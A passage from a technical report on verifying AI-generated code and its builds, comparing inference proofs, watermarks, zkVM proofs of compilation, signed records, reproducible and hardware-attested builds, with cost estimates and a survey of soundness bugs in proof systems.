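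Fingerprints reduce the data needed for the comparison. *TOPLOC* (Ong and Ferrante, 2025) compresses a model's internal values to 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, which would be 16 MB for the two-million-token session. The auditor still needs the weights and gets only statistical evidence. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems warn that someone can fool statistical fingerprints. With LambdaClass, they propose CommitLLM, in which the provider commits to its computation and an auditor checks parts of it. CommitLLM works only for models with public weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also replaces full proofs with checks on samples.

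In *Maverick*, the client checks the server's matrix products, and the server does no extra work. The client in an agent session is usually the operator, so this protects the operator from its model provider but gives the customer nothing to verify.

In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described a fingerprinting method as about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for Llama-2-7B, but acknowledged that the two did not offer identical guarantees. FlashProve has narrowed the speed advantage of such methods.

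A trusted execution environment can run the ordinary floating-point model and sign a statement of which software and weights it loaded. Google and Anthropic have both described such systems. The system in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* aims to protect model weights and users' data, so a customer would need an additional signed statement that names the model. Song objects that the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method is tied to particular GPUs. Google's design does include a protected platform for its own AI chips, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Unlike inference proofs, this approach could also cover an agent's tools and tests, because the same protected machine could run them and sign their results.

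A *watermark* is a hidden signal in the text itself. In code, it can consist of choices that don't change what the program does, such as variable names or the form of a loop. RoSeMary, a research system from 2025, trains a neural network to insert a watermark into code. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the watermark is present without revealing it, because someone who knew the watermark could forge or remove it.

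A watermark supports a weaker claim than a proof of inference. It shows that the code carries the mark, but whoever has the marking tool could also mark code that a person wrote. It does not identify the weights or the prompt. However, a watermark can survive light editing that would break the match between a file and its proof of inference. It also needs enough code, and the three lines of parse.c that copy the message offer few choices beyond the names `n`, `in` and `buf`.

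## Estimating the cost and choosing between a proof and its alternatives

The cost of an inference proof depends mainly on the model's size and the number of tokens. For a compiler, a test runner or a proof checker inside a zkVM, it depends mainly on how many instructions the guest executes. A first estimate is:

proving time ≈ fixed start-up time + (guest instructions ÷ prover's rate) × recursion factor

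Vendors give the rate in megahertz (MHz), meaning millions of guest instructions proved per second. The recursion factor accounts for merging the segment proofs into one short proof. The estimate holds only if the job fits in memory.

### Counting the instructions

An operator can get the cycle count without generating a proof, because a zkVM's executor reports it after a run. Each instruction takes roughly one cycle, and work such as moving memory adds more. In *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025) obtained this count in about a second on average for 58 test programs. They compiled each program with many optimisation settings and found that proving time rose almost linearly with the number of executed instructions, with a correlation of 0.95 on RISC Zero and 0.90 on SP1.

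Suppose the executor counts 10,000 instructions per message in the parse.c test runner. The 8,828 test messages then take about 88 million instructions. At 1.1 MHz, a rate reported for RISC Zero on one H100 graphics card, the proof takes about 80 seconds. Proving the run on the 5.8 million messages needed to catch a bug at a single length would take about 15 hours.

If nobody has adapted the compiler to run as a guest yet, the operator can count the instructions of an ordinary build, for example with the Linux tool `perf stat`. This is only a rough guide, because the guest uses a different instruction set and a 32-bit guest needs several instructions for one 64-bit operation. The count should include every processor core, because the prover has to cover all 160 core-minutes of a build that keeps 16 cores busy for ten minutes.

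Recursion can double proving time. ZKsync, a blockchain project with its own zkVM called Airbender, reported about 17 seconds for the first stage of proving an Ethereum block on one H100 and about 35 seconds with recursion.

Splitting a run into segments stops the prover's memory use from growing with the length of the run, but each segment still has to fit on the graphics card. Xia and colleagues found that a proof about training a model with 13 billion parameters ran out of memory on a 40 GB card but finished on an 80 GB one. The guest is also limited, because a 32-bit program can address at most 4 GB and a large optimised build can need more. Memory use also adds time. On RISC Zero, each transfer of a page (a small block of memory) into or out of the guest takes about 1,130 cycles, according to Gassmann and colleagues.

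### What current zkVMs achieve

| zkVM | Hardware | Test program | Rate | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | one H100 | Fibonacci | 1.1 MHz | 96 bits |
| SP1 Turbo | one H100 | Fibonacci | 3.45 MHz | 100 bits |
| Airbender | one H100 | Fibonacci | 21.8 MHz | – |
| OpenVM 2.0 | 16 RTX 5090s | CoreMark | 139 MHz | 100 bits |

The first three rates come from a 2025 test by ZKsync, which competes with the other two vendors, and newer versions of their products have appeared since. The security levels for RISC Zero and SP1 come from a 2025 comparison by Starknet, another competitor. A Fibonacci program adds numbers in a loop and rarely accesses memory, so every system performs better on it than on typical programs.

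The OpenVM figures come from *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* (Sun, 2026), an announcement by Axiom, which develops this zkVM. CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors that sorts lists, multiplies matrices and runs a state machine, is the closest published workload to a compiler. The rate works out to 8.7 MHz per card.

*Benchmarks Report* (2026) independently compared 15 proof systems on an Apple M1 computer, but only on hashing and digital signatures. RISC Zero took about 12.5 milliseconds to check a 218 KB proof, and Jolt took about 260 milliseconds. Many systems needed 2 to 10 GB of memory even for these small tasks.

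Ethproofs (2025), a site that tracks proofs of Ethereum blocks, estimates the cost of a proof by multiplying the number of graphics cards by the proving time and the median hourly rent for an RTX 5090, typically $0.37 to $0.47. In April, *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) reported 4.4 seconds per block on 16 cards, or 70 card-seconds. By the Ethproofs formula, that costs about $0.008, which agrees with Sun's figure of $0.01. Ethproofs also reports that the average cost across all provers on the site fell from $1.69 to $0.0376 per block during 2025.

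Adding GPUs shortens proving time but raises the cost of each proof. In July, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reported the average time to prove a block with a preview of OpenVM 2.1. Four GPUs took 5.0 seconds and 16 took 2.4, about half the time at nearly twice the rental cost per block. Axiom advises against using the preview in production. In October, an Ethereum Foundation engineer ran OpenVM on a test network with eight GPUs for each version of the Ethereum software. The proofs took 6 to 7 seconds, according to *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (EconoTimes, 2026), and he told the network's validators to keep re-executing blocks for now.

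The speeds of proof systems are comparable only at the same security level, which measures how much work it would take to forge a proof. At 100 bits, a forger needs about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Many STARK-based systems reach their advertised level only if certain mathematical conjectures hold, and researchers disproved some of these in 2025. According to *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), a system advertised at 100 bits might provide only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier.

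His team at the Ethereum Foundation asked zkVM developers to reach 100 bits of security without relying on conjectures by May 2026, and 128 bits by the end of the year. Axiom says OpenVM 2.0 meets the first target. *Benchmarks Report* found that six of its 15 systems had 96 to 100 bits. Seven of the 15 did not provide zero-knowledge, which rules them out for an operator who needs to keep source code secret.

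### How far Ethereum results carry over to compilers

Most published zkVM results are for Ethereum blocks, and they are a misleading guide to how much computation it would take to prove a compiler run. Blocks consist largely of hashing and signature checks, for which zkVMs have special circuits. Succinct's *Introducing SP1 Reth* explains that these operations account for most of the computation in proving a block, so the zkVM's general overhead matters very little.

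A compiler spends its time reading text, following pointers, looking up names and choosing between branches. No special circuit covers these operations, so the general overhead accounts for nearly all of the proving work. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that 99.7% of Ethereum blocks took less than 12 seconds to prove, but an operator can't infer from this how long it would take to prove a build.

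The CoreMark rate is a better basis, though probably still optimistic. CoreMark works on a few kilobytes of data, while an optimising compiler can use hundreds of megabytes and would spend many more cycles moving memory.

### Lowering the cost

A *precompile* is a special circuit that replaces thousands of ordinary instructions with equations written for one operation. A compiler guest needs one for SHA-256, to hash its input and output. The precompile saves little on a 2.4 KB file, which has only about 38 blocks of 64 bytes. It saves far more for a linker guest that hashes a 100 MB program, because hashing 1.6 million blocks without it would take billions of instructions.

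The settings used to compile the guest also affect proving time. In tests by Gassmann and colleagues, the standard optimisation levels cut proving time by about half on average, compared with unoptimised code. Inlining, which copies a function's body into the place that calls it, helped most.

Some optimisations that make code run faster on an ordinary processor make it slower to prove. In one example, the usual replacement of a division with several faster instructions made the code 3.5 times faster on a PC processor, but it took 40% longer to prove on RISC Zero, where all instructions take about the same amount of work to prove. So the squaring program's `x % 97` may be faster to prove as one remainder instruction.

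Gassmann and colleagues also searched automatically for better combinations of optimisations. The resulting programs were up to 2.2 times faster than those compiled at the highest standard optimisation level, though the typical gain was much smaller. For cryptographic programs, proving time fell by an average of 3.5% on RISC Zero and 6.8% on SP1.

The search also found a security bug, which Succinct's developers fixed. One combination seemed to cut a program's cycle count by 59%, but SP1 had silently stopped the program partway through and still produced a proof that passed verification. An operator who tunes a compiler guest should therefore repeat the comparison with an ordinary build.

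Xia and colleagues point out that speeding up one operation inside a prover often moves the bottleneck to another. Hardware is therefore better judged by the time it takes to generate a complete proof of the operator's own guest program.

### What ten megabytes of C would take

Ron and Monperrus's proofs took about 11 seconds longer for each extra kilobyte of random C. At that rate, 10 MB of source would take about 31 hours on their desktop. Library code took less time per kilobyte. A line drawn from the smallest file size and shortest proof time to the largest size and longest time rises by about 5.5 seconds per kilobyte for OpenSSL and 3.5 for libsodium. At those rates, 10 MB would take about 15 and 10 hours.

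These figures leave out the fixed part of each proof, which takes about 55 seconds. If the 10 MB came in 1,000 files and the prover repeated the fixed part for each, the repetition would add 15 hours. A prover that keeps running between files might avoid most of that time.

The larger problem is that ChibiCC doesn't optimise the code it generates, and most real projects use a compiler that does. At the speed Ron and Monperrus measured on their largest file, ChibiCC would compile 10 MB of source in about 8 seconds without a proof. If Clang needed 80 seconds for the same source, its proof would take about ten times as long as ChibiCC's, or 13 days on the same desktop.

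Nobody seems to have published instruction counts for GCC, Clang or rustc running as guests, so any figure for them is an estimate. The next table assumes that a compiler executes 3 billion instructions per second on one core and that compiling in the guest takes the same number of instructions. It uses the rates given above and leaves out any extra recursion time.

| Prover | One second of compiling | Ten minutes of compiling |
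|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero, one H100 | 45 minutes | 19 days |
| SP1 Turbo, one H100 | 14 minutes | 6 days |
| Airbender, one H100 | 2.3 minutes | 23 hours |
| OpenVM 2.0, 16 RTX 5090s | 22 seconds | 3.6 hours |

At $0.42 per card-hour, proving the ten-minute build in the last row would cost about $24. If the 16 cards stayed within 10 kW, the limit that the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set for proving at home, the proof would use at most 36 kWh of electricity.

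The table does not include the work of getting the compiler to run as a guest. GCC, Clang and rustc expect an operating system, and on current PCs they are 64-bit programs. The OpenVM 2.1 preview supports 64-bit guests, which removes the second obstacle.

### When a proof beats rebuilding

Suppose N people each want to confirm a build. If everyone rebuilds it, the total time is N × R, where R is the time for one rebuild. With a proof, the total is P + N × V, where P is the proving time and V is the time for one check. The proof saves time overall if

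N > P ÷ (R − V)

and only if V is smaller than R. If checking takes longer than rebuilding, no number of checkers makes the proof worthwhile.

For files as small as parse.c, rebuilding is faster than even the 12.5-millisecond check in *Benchmarks Report*. Ron and Monperrus's slowest proof took 979 seconds and the slowest ordinary compilation 66.5 milliseconds, presumably for the same file. With a 12.5-millisecond check, proving that file once and checking the proof would take less total time than rebuilding only if more than about 18,000 checkers each avoided a rebuild.

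Longer builds need fewer checkers to break even because the time to check a merged proof hardly grows. For a ten-minute build on one core, with a check of 0.1 seconds and the overhead of about 8,600 that Ron and Monperrus measured for the median program, the proof takes 60 days and breaks even after about 8,600 checkers. When R is much larger than V, the break-even number is roughly the overhead.

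On the 16-card cluster, the same build would take 3.6 hours to prove, and the formula gives 22 checkers. But this treats an hour on 16 graphics cards as equal to an hour on one processor core, so it is fairer to compare the costs in money. If a core costs five cents an hour, each rebuild costs 0.8 cents, and the $24 proof pays off after about 2,900 checkers.

Including engineers' time can change the result. If each customer needs an engineer to spend an hour, at $100, finding and installing an old toolchain, the $24 proof pays for itself with the first customer. But the operator must also adapt the compiler to the zkVM, which could cost far more than $24.

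The formula also assumes that all N people would otherwise rebuild. Often one auditor could rebuild and sign the result, and everyone else could check the signature. A proof is worth producing only if the checkers don't want to rely on such an auditor. This is true of blockchains, where every validator normally repeats every transaction and none trusts the others. LayerZero has built a blockchain called Zero whose validators check proofs instead, according to The Block.

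### Signed build records

The cheapest alternative to a proof is for the build system to record what it did and sign the record. SLSA sets levels of assurance for such records, and the in-toto project defines formats for them. Help Net Security's *Witness* describes a tool from the in-toto project that wraps the build command and writes a signed file listing the build's inputs, command and output files.

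The customer's copy of Witness then checks the file against a policy, which lists each build step, the evidence required for it and the public keys accepted for verifying that evidence. For parse.c, the customer could require a compilation step, signed by the operator's build server, whose input has the hash h. The check works offline if the customer has the signed policy, the product and the public key.

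Signing a few hashes takes almost no computation and requires no changes to the compiler. But the customer has to trust the build server and whoever holds its key. Someone who steals the key can sign a false record that a backdoored program was built from the real parse.c. Witness's tutorial uses the same key to sign the build and the policy, and Help Net Security warns that in production, one stolen file would let an attacker forge both. If the customer is checking the operator, the operator should not control the policy key.

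### Reproducible builds

In a reproducible build, independent parties compile the same source in the same way and compare the results byte for byte. If an attacker compromises one build server and alters the program it produces, the results will not match. Customers can rebuild the program themselves, or accept it if several organisations that are unlikely to collude report the same hash.

Ron and Monperrus write that this requires each party to have the whole toolchain, an environment that always gives the same result, and about as much computing power as the original build used. Compilers that behave differently from run to run, undisclosed patches and small differences between machines all cause mismatches, which look the same as an attack until someone investigates them.

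Containers package a program together with the files it needs, but they don't guarantee that a build can be reproduced. Ron and Monperrus cite a 2026 paper on this by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, *Docker does not guarantee reproducibility*. A finished container image has fixed contents, but developers usually share the recipe for the image, and an instruction such as "install GCC" fetches whatever version is current that day. The compiled program can also include the time of the build or the path of its directory, as Wheeler found with GCC.

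Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a backdoor in the compiler that all the parties used. Diverse double-compiling addresses that, but it needs a reproducible build.

### Builds attested by hardware

A trusted execution environment lets the compiler run at close to normal speed on someone else's computer. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for software builds.

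The processor hashes the software it loads into the protected area to produce a measurement. The compiler runs in this area, where the computer's owner can neither change nor observe it. The processor then signs a *quote* that contains the measurement and can also contain hashes of the source and the output. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with the expected values.

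The check is fast, and the source can stay secret, but the verifier must also trust the chip maker, its keys and the design of the protected area. A flaw in the chip or a leaked signing key would let an attacker produce valid quotes for builds that never happened. The toolchain has to run inside the protected area, though it doesn't need the rewriting that a zkVM guest does.

| Method | What the customer trusts | Cost | How it fails |
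|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The build server and its key | One signature per step | A stolen key signs a false record |
| Reproducible build | Its own rebuild, or that the rebuilders don't collude | One full build per rebuilder, plus work to remove differences | Harmless differences cause false alarms |
| Attested build | The chip maker and the protected area | Close to an ordinary build | A chip flaw or leaked key allows false quotes |
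| Proof of compilation | The zkVM and its cryptography | Hundreds to thousands of times the build | A zkVM bug allows a false proof |

With all four methods, the customer also has to trust the compiler.

### Choosing by situation

| Situation | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has the source and the compiler | Rebuild | It is faster than checking a proof for small files, and needs no new trust |
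| One company builds and uses the program | Signed record | The company already trusts its own build server |
| The source is public and has many users | Several independent rebuilders who sign their results | A few rebuilds serve everyone |
| The source is secret and the customer accepts the chip maker | Attested build | It works with large projects at near-normal speed |
| The source is secret and the customer trusts no outside party | Zero-knowledge proof of compilation | No other method removes the need for a trusted party |
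| A smart contract has to check the build | Proof of compilation in a small format such as Groth16 | The contract cannot rebuild, and would otherwise rely on a signer |
| Auditors will check the build years later | Proof of compilation, with the toolchain archived as well | The toolchain may no longer run |
| A large C++ or Rust project ships this week | Attested or reproducible build | Nobody has published a working zkVM guest for such a compiler |

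An operator can also combine methods by proving the compilation of parse.c, which handles messages from strangers, and using signed records for the rest of the project. The record for the assembly step would list the hash of parse.c's assembly code among its inputs, and the customer would compare that hash with the one in the receipt. The customer would still have to trust the build server to assemble and link the program, but not to compile its most exposed file.

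## Checking a proof and the ways a check goes wrong

The customer receives a program to install and the operator's receipt for parse.c. RISC Zero's `verify` function can establish that a guest with a certain ImageID published certain outputs. The customer still has to check that this is the right guest and that the outputs match the files it has.

### The checks in order

1. **Get the program identifier from a trusted source.** An ImageID that arrives with the receipt is worthless, because the operator can build a fake ChibiCC and send its ImageID along with a valid receipt. The check succeeds and nothing looks wrong. The customer should take the ImageID from an auditor or, if possible, rebuild the guest and compute it. RISC Zero and SP1 can both build guests in a fixed container, so that different people are more likely to get the same identifier.
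2. **Hash the source, headers and options.** The customer computes these hashes from its own copies. If it takes them from the receipt instead, it will accept a proof about an older parse.c or a doctored header, again without any warning. A mismatch isn't always fraud. Git on Windows can convert line endings, which adds a byte to every line of parse.c and changes its hash.
3. **Verify the receipt with a pinned version of the verifier.** The version should have no known soundness flaw, because a flawed verifier accepts forged receipts as readily as honest ones. The customer should then try a receipt for a different program and one with a few altered bytes. If either passes, the customer's script is probably ignoring the error that `verify` returns.
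4. **Compare every committed output with the file received.** A customer who verifies the receipt and then installs the attached program without hashing it has checked nothing about that program. It would find out only when the program misbehaved.
5. **Read the guest.** The customer should list what the guest commits and what it accepts from the host without checking. A guest that hashes parse.c but not its headers produces a valid receipt for a weaker claim than the customer expects. The guest's libraries matter too, since a flaw in one can make the proof meaningless.
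6. **Record the security level and the versions.** The record should include the ImageID, the zkVM's version and the date the receipt arrived. Without it, a customer who reads about a flaw a year later can't tell which of its programs to check again.

Smart contracts can fail at the fourth step too. In June 2026, attackers took about $2.1 million from an old contract of Aztec, a privacy project, and four days later about $2 million from another. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* reports that the second attacker withdrew assets while passing the on-chain verification checks. The security firm BlockSec blamed both thefts on public inputs that the contracts had not properly tied to the proof.

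### What a security level measures

All Bitcoin miners together compute roughly 10²¹ hashes per second. At that rate, a forger would need about 20 minutes to make the 2⁸⁰ attempts required at 80 bits of security, two and a half years for 2⁹⁶, 40 years for 2¹⁰⁰ and about 11 billion years for 2¹²⁸. Real miners couldn't do this, because their machines compute only Bitcoin's own hash and each forgery attempt takes more than one hash. But a receipt that an auditor will check in twenty years should have a comfortable margin.

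The customer should also record whether the level depends on unproven conjectures. If the operator converted the receipt to Groth16, the weaker of the two proof systems sets the level.

A security level assumes that the designers and programmers made no mistakes. A soundness bug can let an attacker forge proofs with little computation, whatever the advertised security level.

### Receipts without a proof

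Even a small file takes over a minute to prove, so developers usually test their programs without a proof. In RISC Zero, the environment variable `RISC0_DEV_MODE` turns on a development mode, in which the prover runs the guest and returns a receipt that contains the journal but no cryptographic proof. A verifier accepts this receipt only if it is also in development mode. SP1 has a similar mock prover, and both projects provide test contracts that accept such receipts.

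Anyone can write a fake receipt with whatever journal they like, and it would pass if the customer had copied its verifier's settings from a developer's laptop with development mode on. A fake is barely larger than its journal, whereas a real receipt contains a proof of about 200 KB unless it uses Groth16, whose proofs are also small. A small file is therefore a warning sign but not conclusive. A better defence is to build the verifier with RISC Zero's option that disables development mode, and then confirm that it rejects a fake.

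### Missing constraints

The equations in a proof system, called constraints, often check an answer that the prover worked out elsewhere. *Formally Verifying Noir Zero Knowledge Programs with NAVe* (Antonino and Jain, 2026) gives an example in Noir, a language for writing such constraints. The program uses the inverse of a number x, which is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by x. Computing the inverse step by step takes 379 constraints, but having the prover supply it and checking that the product is 1 takes only two.

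In the field of 97 numbers from the squaring example, the inverse of 10 is 68, because 680 is 7·97 + 1. If the developer forgets the check, the prover can supply 5 or any other number, and the proof will still verify. An honest prover always supplies 68, so ordinary tests never reveal the mistake.

To find such gaps in zkVMs, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, built a tool that plays the dishonest prover:

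1. It generates two programs that compute the same thing in different ways, such as a % (b + c) and a % ((c + 0) + b).
2. It merges them into one program that reports success if the results agree.
3. It runs the merged program normally. A crash or a disagreement indicates a bug.
4. It runs the program again and changes the effect of one instruction. If the program now reports a disagreement but the verifier accepts the proof, a constraint is missing.

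In one test on RISC Zero, a program had to compute 7 % 5. The tool made the remainder instruction divide by 7 instead of 5, which gave 0 instead of 2. The verifier accepted the resulting proof that 7 % 5 = 0.

The same gap affected every instruction that reads two registers and writes to a third, including subtraction. Compilers often compare names by subtracting characters, so a dishonest operator might have been able to make ChibiCC treat two different names as the same.

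RISC Zero had already been through security audits. Its developers classed the bug as critical, paid a $50,000 bounty, released a fix in version 2.1.0 and moved all their clients to it. A customer should therefore reject receipts from versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, as well as those from 3.0.0 and 3.0.1, which have the `sys_read` flaw.

Hochrainer and colleagues tested six zkVMs and found three soundness bugs and eight *completeness* bugs in RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. Completeness bugs make the system reject valid runs. They can prevent an honest operator from getting a receipt, but they don't let a dishonest operator forge one.

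They found nothing in SP1, OpenVM or Pico, but this does not show that those systems are safe. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical flaw in an OpenVM library that an AI auditor found and people then confirmed. The library checks *pairings*, operations on elliptic curves that Groth16 and some signature schemes use. It accepted a helper value from the prover without fully checking it, so a dishonest prover could make any pairing equation appear true. OpenVM's proof system was sound, but a guest that used this library to check an auditor's signature could have accepted a forged one. OpenVM 1.6.0 fixed the flaw.

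### Challenges that don't cover everything

The Fiat–Shamir method is safe only if the hash that produces the random numbers covers every value that the later check depends on.

The sumcheck example from the proof of inference shows what can go wrong. The true sum of the four products is 34. The prover sends a polynomial g for which g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed sum, and the verifier replies with the random number 10. Many systems save space by leaving out the coefficient of x, which the verifier can calculate from the claimed sum.

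Suppose the code hashes the polynomial but not the claimed sum H:

1. The cheating prover sends 0 for both the constant and the coefficient of x². The polynomial must then be g(x) = Hx.
2. It hashes this message. Suppose the result is again 10.
3. With the real lists, the next step works only if g(10) is 33. The prover solves 10·H = 33 and gets H = 13, since 130 wraps to 33.
4. It claims that the sum is 13 and does everything else honestly.

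The verifier accepts 13 instead of 34. If the hash had covered H, changing H would have changed the 10, and the prover would have had to start again.

In this example, the prover has to take whichever false sum comes out, but in real systems it has more freedom. The security firm OtterSec found mistakes of this kind in six systems (*Unfaithful Claims*, 2026). In Jolt, the hash omitted internal claims that connect the stages of the proof. An attacker could therefore choose a false output first, then solve a small set of linear equations for the claims that would make that output pass verification.

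| System | What the hash left out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claims that connect the stages of the proof | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's total for the lookup check | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the output | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
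| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Totals for memory reads, writes and lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |

Each fix took only a line or two of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why the mistake keeps happening. Academic papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol and leave out what to hash. In systems built from separate modules, each module's programmers may assume that another module hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to leave out values that seem harmless.

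Tests don't help much, because they run an honest prover. Random changes to a proof almost never produce a forgery, because a forger has to solve equations, which a general fuzzer doesn't do. One precaution is to make the code automatically hash every value it reads from the proof. Binius64 was built around this idea, but its public inputs came from outside the proof and the code never hashed them.

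OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes a simpler mistake. The verifier for Dusk, a blockchain with private transactions, used four numbers from the prover without checking them against the commitments. In the squaring example, this would be like accepting a value for Q(10) without its path up the Merkle tree. The prover could then pick whatever numbers made the equation hold, so an attacker could have created unlimited amounts of Dusk's currency.

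### Flaws in recursion and setup

A check of a merged proof must confirm that each segment starts in the state where the previous one ended and that the last segment reaches the program's normal exit. zkSecurity reported that an earlier version of Jolt did not check the exit, so a dishonest prover could stop a run early and get an incorrect output accepted. Jolt's verifier also took the memory layout from the proof, which let a prover overwrite the output. Jolt's developers have fixed both bugs.

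In January 2025, Succinct released version 4 of SP1 to fix several soundness flaws in version 3, including one in its recursion. ZKsync had a similar problem. It proves batches of transactions with separate circuits for memory, basic operations and special functions, and a final circuit checks that their inputs and outputs match. According to ZK Nation's *Incident Report*, the system did not properly bind the commitments for pairing checks, so the values passed between circuits could be wrong even if each circuit was correct. ZKsync deployed an emergency upgrade and says nobody exploited the flaw.

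Converting receipts to Groth16 adds another risk because Groth16 needs a trusted setup, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers from that setup can forge proofs. A careless setup can be just as harmful. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) explains that FoomCash, a lottery run by smart contracts, lost $2.26 million because its verifier used the same value for two constants, gamma and delta.

The verifier calculates a value L from the public inputs and combines it with gamma. It also combines a value C from the proof with delta. If gamma and delta are equal, a forger without a witness can set C to −L so that the two cancel, then copy the rest of the proof from the public verifying key. zkSecurity traces two exploits to faulty setups. A customer checking a Groth16 receipt should therefore use the zkVM's official verifier, never one that the operator set up.

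### The Payy theft

In September 2026, an attacker drained the bridge of Payy Network, a payments system. The bridge was the contract that held its users' deposits on Ethereum. Protos' *DeFi hack attack* put the loss at $1.8 million, and Tan and colleagues put it at around $1.9 million. Payy paused all operations. White, in *Payy Network bridge fully drained of $1.8 million*, reports that the company ruled out a compromised key, social engineering and an attack on its off-chain systems, but did not at first name the cause.

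Tan and colleagues, citing Payy's post-mortem, write that the attacker forged a withdrawal even though Payy's circuit was correct. They attribute the theft to a bug in Noir/Barretenberg, the proof system Payy used. The fix they cite is titled "small subgroup ipa bug". An IPA, or inner-product argument, proves the sum of the pairwise products of two lists, much as sumcheck does.

A review of Payy's own circuit could not have found this bug. Antonino and Jain's tool, NAVe, checks whether a Noir program's constraints express what its developer intended, but it works on the program before the proof system processes it. Someone who produces a proof about parse.c also depends on code that other people wrote, even if the guest is correct.

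### Why a forgery leaves no trace

With a soundness bug, the verifier's equations have solutions for some false statements, and a forged proof is one of those solutions. The verifier checks only the equations, so it can't detect the forgery. In the sumcheck example, an honest prover could have sent every message after the false claim of 13. If the proof is zero-knowledge, its values also look random whether the statement is true or false.

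Payy noticed the theft because the money was gone, but a bug in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions, could have let an attacker create coins undetected. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* describes a missing constraint in Orchard, the part of Zcash that hides amounts and transaction histories. The bug was present from May 2022 until an emergency fix on 1 June 2026. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found it with Claude Opus 4.8 one day after the model's release and used it to create unlimited counterfeit coins on a local test network.

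Hornby and his colleagues think nobody exploited the bug earlier, but no cryptographic method can confirm this. They propose a network upgrade that would let Zcash prove the integrity of its supply.

Forged receipts for parse.c would be similarly hard to find. Once the zkVM's developers fix a bug, the new verifier usually can't separate old forgeries from old honest receipts. A change to the hash or the constraints makes it reject both. The customer can recompile the source if it has it. Otherwise it has three main ways to limit the damage:

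- **Re-proving.** The operator proves the same compilation again with the fixed version, which takes about 80 seconds for parse.c. It needs to have kept the source, the options and the guest, so the contract should require this. The new assembly should be identical to the old. If it isn't, or if the operator can't produce a new receipt, the customer should investigate.
- **Expiry.** The customer accepts a receipt only for a limited time, or only while its zkVM version is on an approved list. The period should start on the date the customer received the receipt, because an operator could give a forged receipt an earlier date.
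- **Several provers.** The operator proves the compilation in two unrelated zkVMs, and the customer checks that both receipts contain the same assembly. An attacker then has to forge both. This roughly doubles the cost of proving, and the systems need to be truly different. Two zkVMs that share a proof library can share its bugs, and two guests that the same faulty compiler built can make the same mistake.

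### Verifying the proof systems themselves

The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM initiative aims to prove mathematically that zkVMs are sound. Its best-known component is *ArkLib*, a Lean library for proof systems. *ArkLib* lists sumcheck, FRI and the Fiat–Shamir method among the protocols it formalises. A companion library provides tools for reasoning about attackers who make random queries. Formalising a protocol means writing it and its security claims in Lean, but some of the proofs may still be incomplete.

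Other projects have proved parts of what a zkVM needs. The Cairo theorem covers only the equations for a processor, and the Isabelle formalisation covers only the STARK protocol. Nobody appears to have published a proof that covers the equations, the protocol and the running code of a zkVM in production.

Succinct's work with Claude concerned the written protocol for VEIL, its method for adding zero-knowledge to systems like SP1. VEIL depends on about 30 pages of arguments that no outside expert had reviewed. Claude's Lean proofs revealed an error in a claim of *perfect* zero-knowledge. The protocol has only *statistical* zero-knowledge, in which a proof may reveal a negligible amount of information. The error makes no difference in practice because the Fiat–Shamir step weakens the guarantee in the same way.

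According to Succinct, the exercise took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, while formalising a proof by hand often takes ten times as long. People spent most of that one to two times on the definitions and theorem statements, which they have to check by eye. Claude sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there is". "For every lock there is a key" means that each lock has some key that opens it, but "there is a key for every lock" can mean that a single key opens them all, which is a much stronger claim.

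Claude also defined dishonest provers that knew less than a real attacker would. A soundness theorem about such provers can have a correct proof and still not rule out real attacks. Succinct's staff found most of these problems only once they could read the Lean and English statements side by side, and they recommend writing the definitions by hand. They also say the work doesn't replace peer review.

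The flaws in this section show how much a proof would have to cover:

| Flaw | Where it was | What a proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero's 7 % 5 = 0 | The equations for the processor | Whether every run that satisfies the equations follows the RISC-V rules |
| Claims missing from Jolt's hash | The verifier's code | The code that runs, including what it hashes |
| OpenVM's pairing check | A guest library | The library, which a proof about the zkVM leaves out |
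| ZKsync's unbound commitments | The link between circuits | All the circuits together |
| VEIL's claim of perfect zero-knowledge | The paper | The mathematics of the protocol |

Most production provers are written in Rust, so a Lean theorem about a protocol guarantees nothing about their code. FlashProve has the same gap between its Lean proofs and its code. Tools such as Aeneas and Hax can translate Rust code into Lean, where someone can prove that the code follows an ArkLib specification. Attempting such a proof would have exposed Jolt's missing hash inputs if the specification had listed them.

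The verifier matters more than the prover here. If the verifier and the equations are correct, a bug in the prover can stop an honest operator from getting a receipt but can't make a false one pass. The verifier is also much smaller, so it is the sensible place to start. The Rust compiler could still miscompile a verified verifier written in Rust, just as it could miscompile a guest program.
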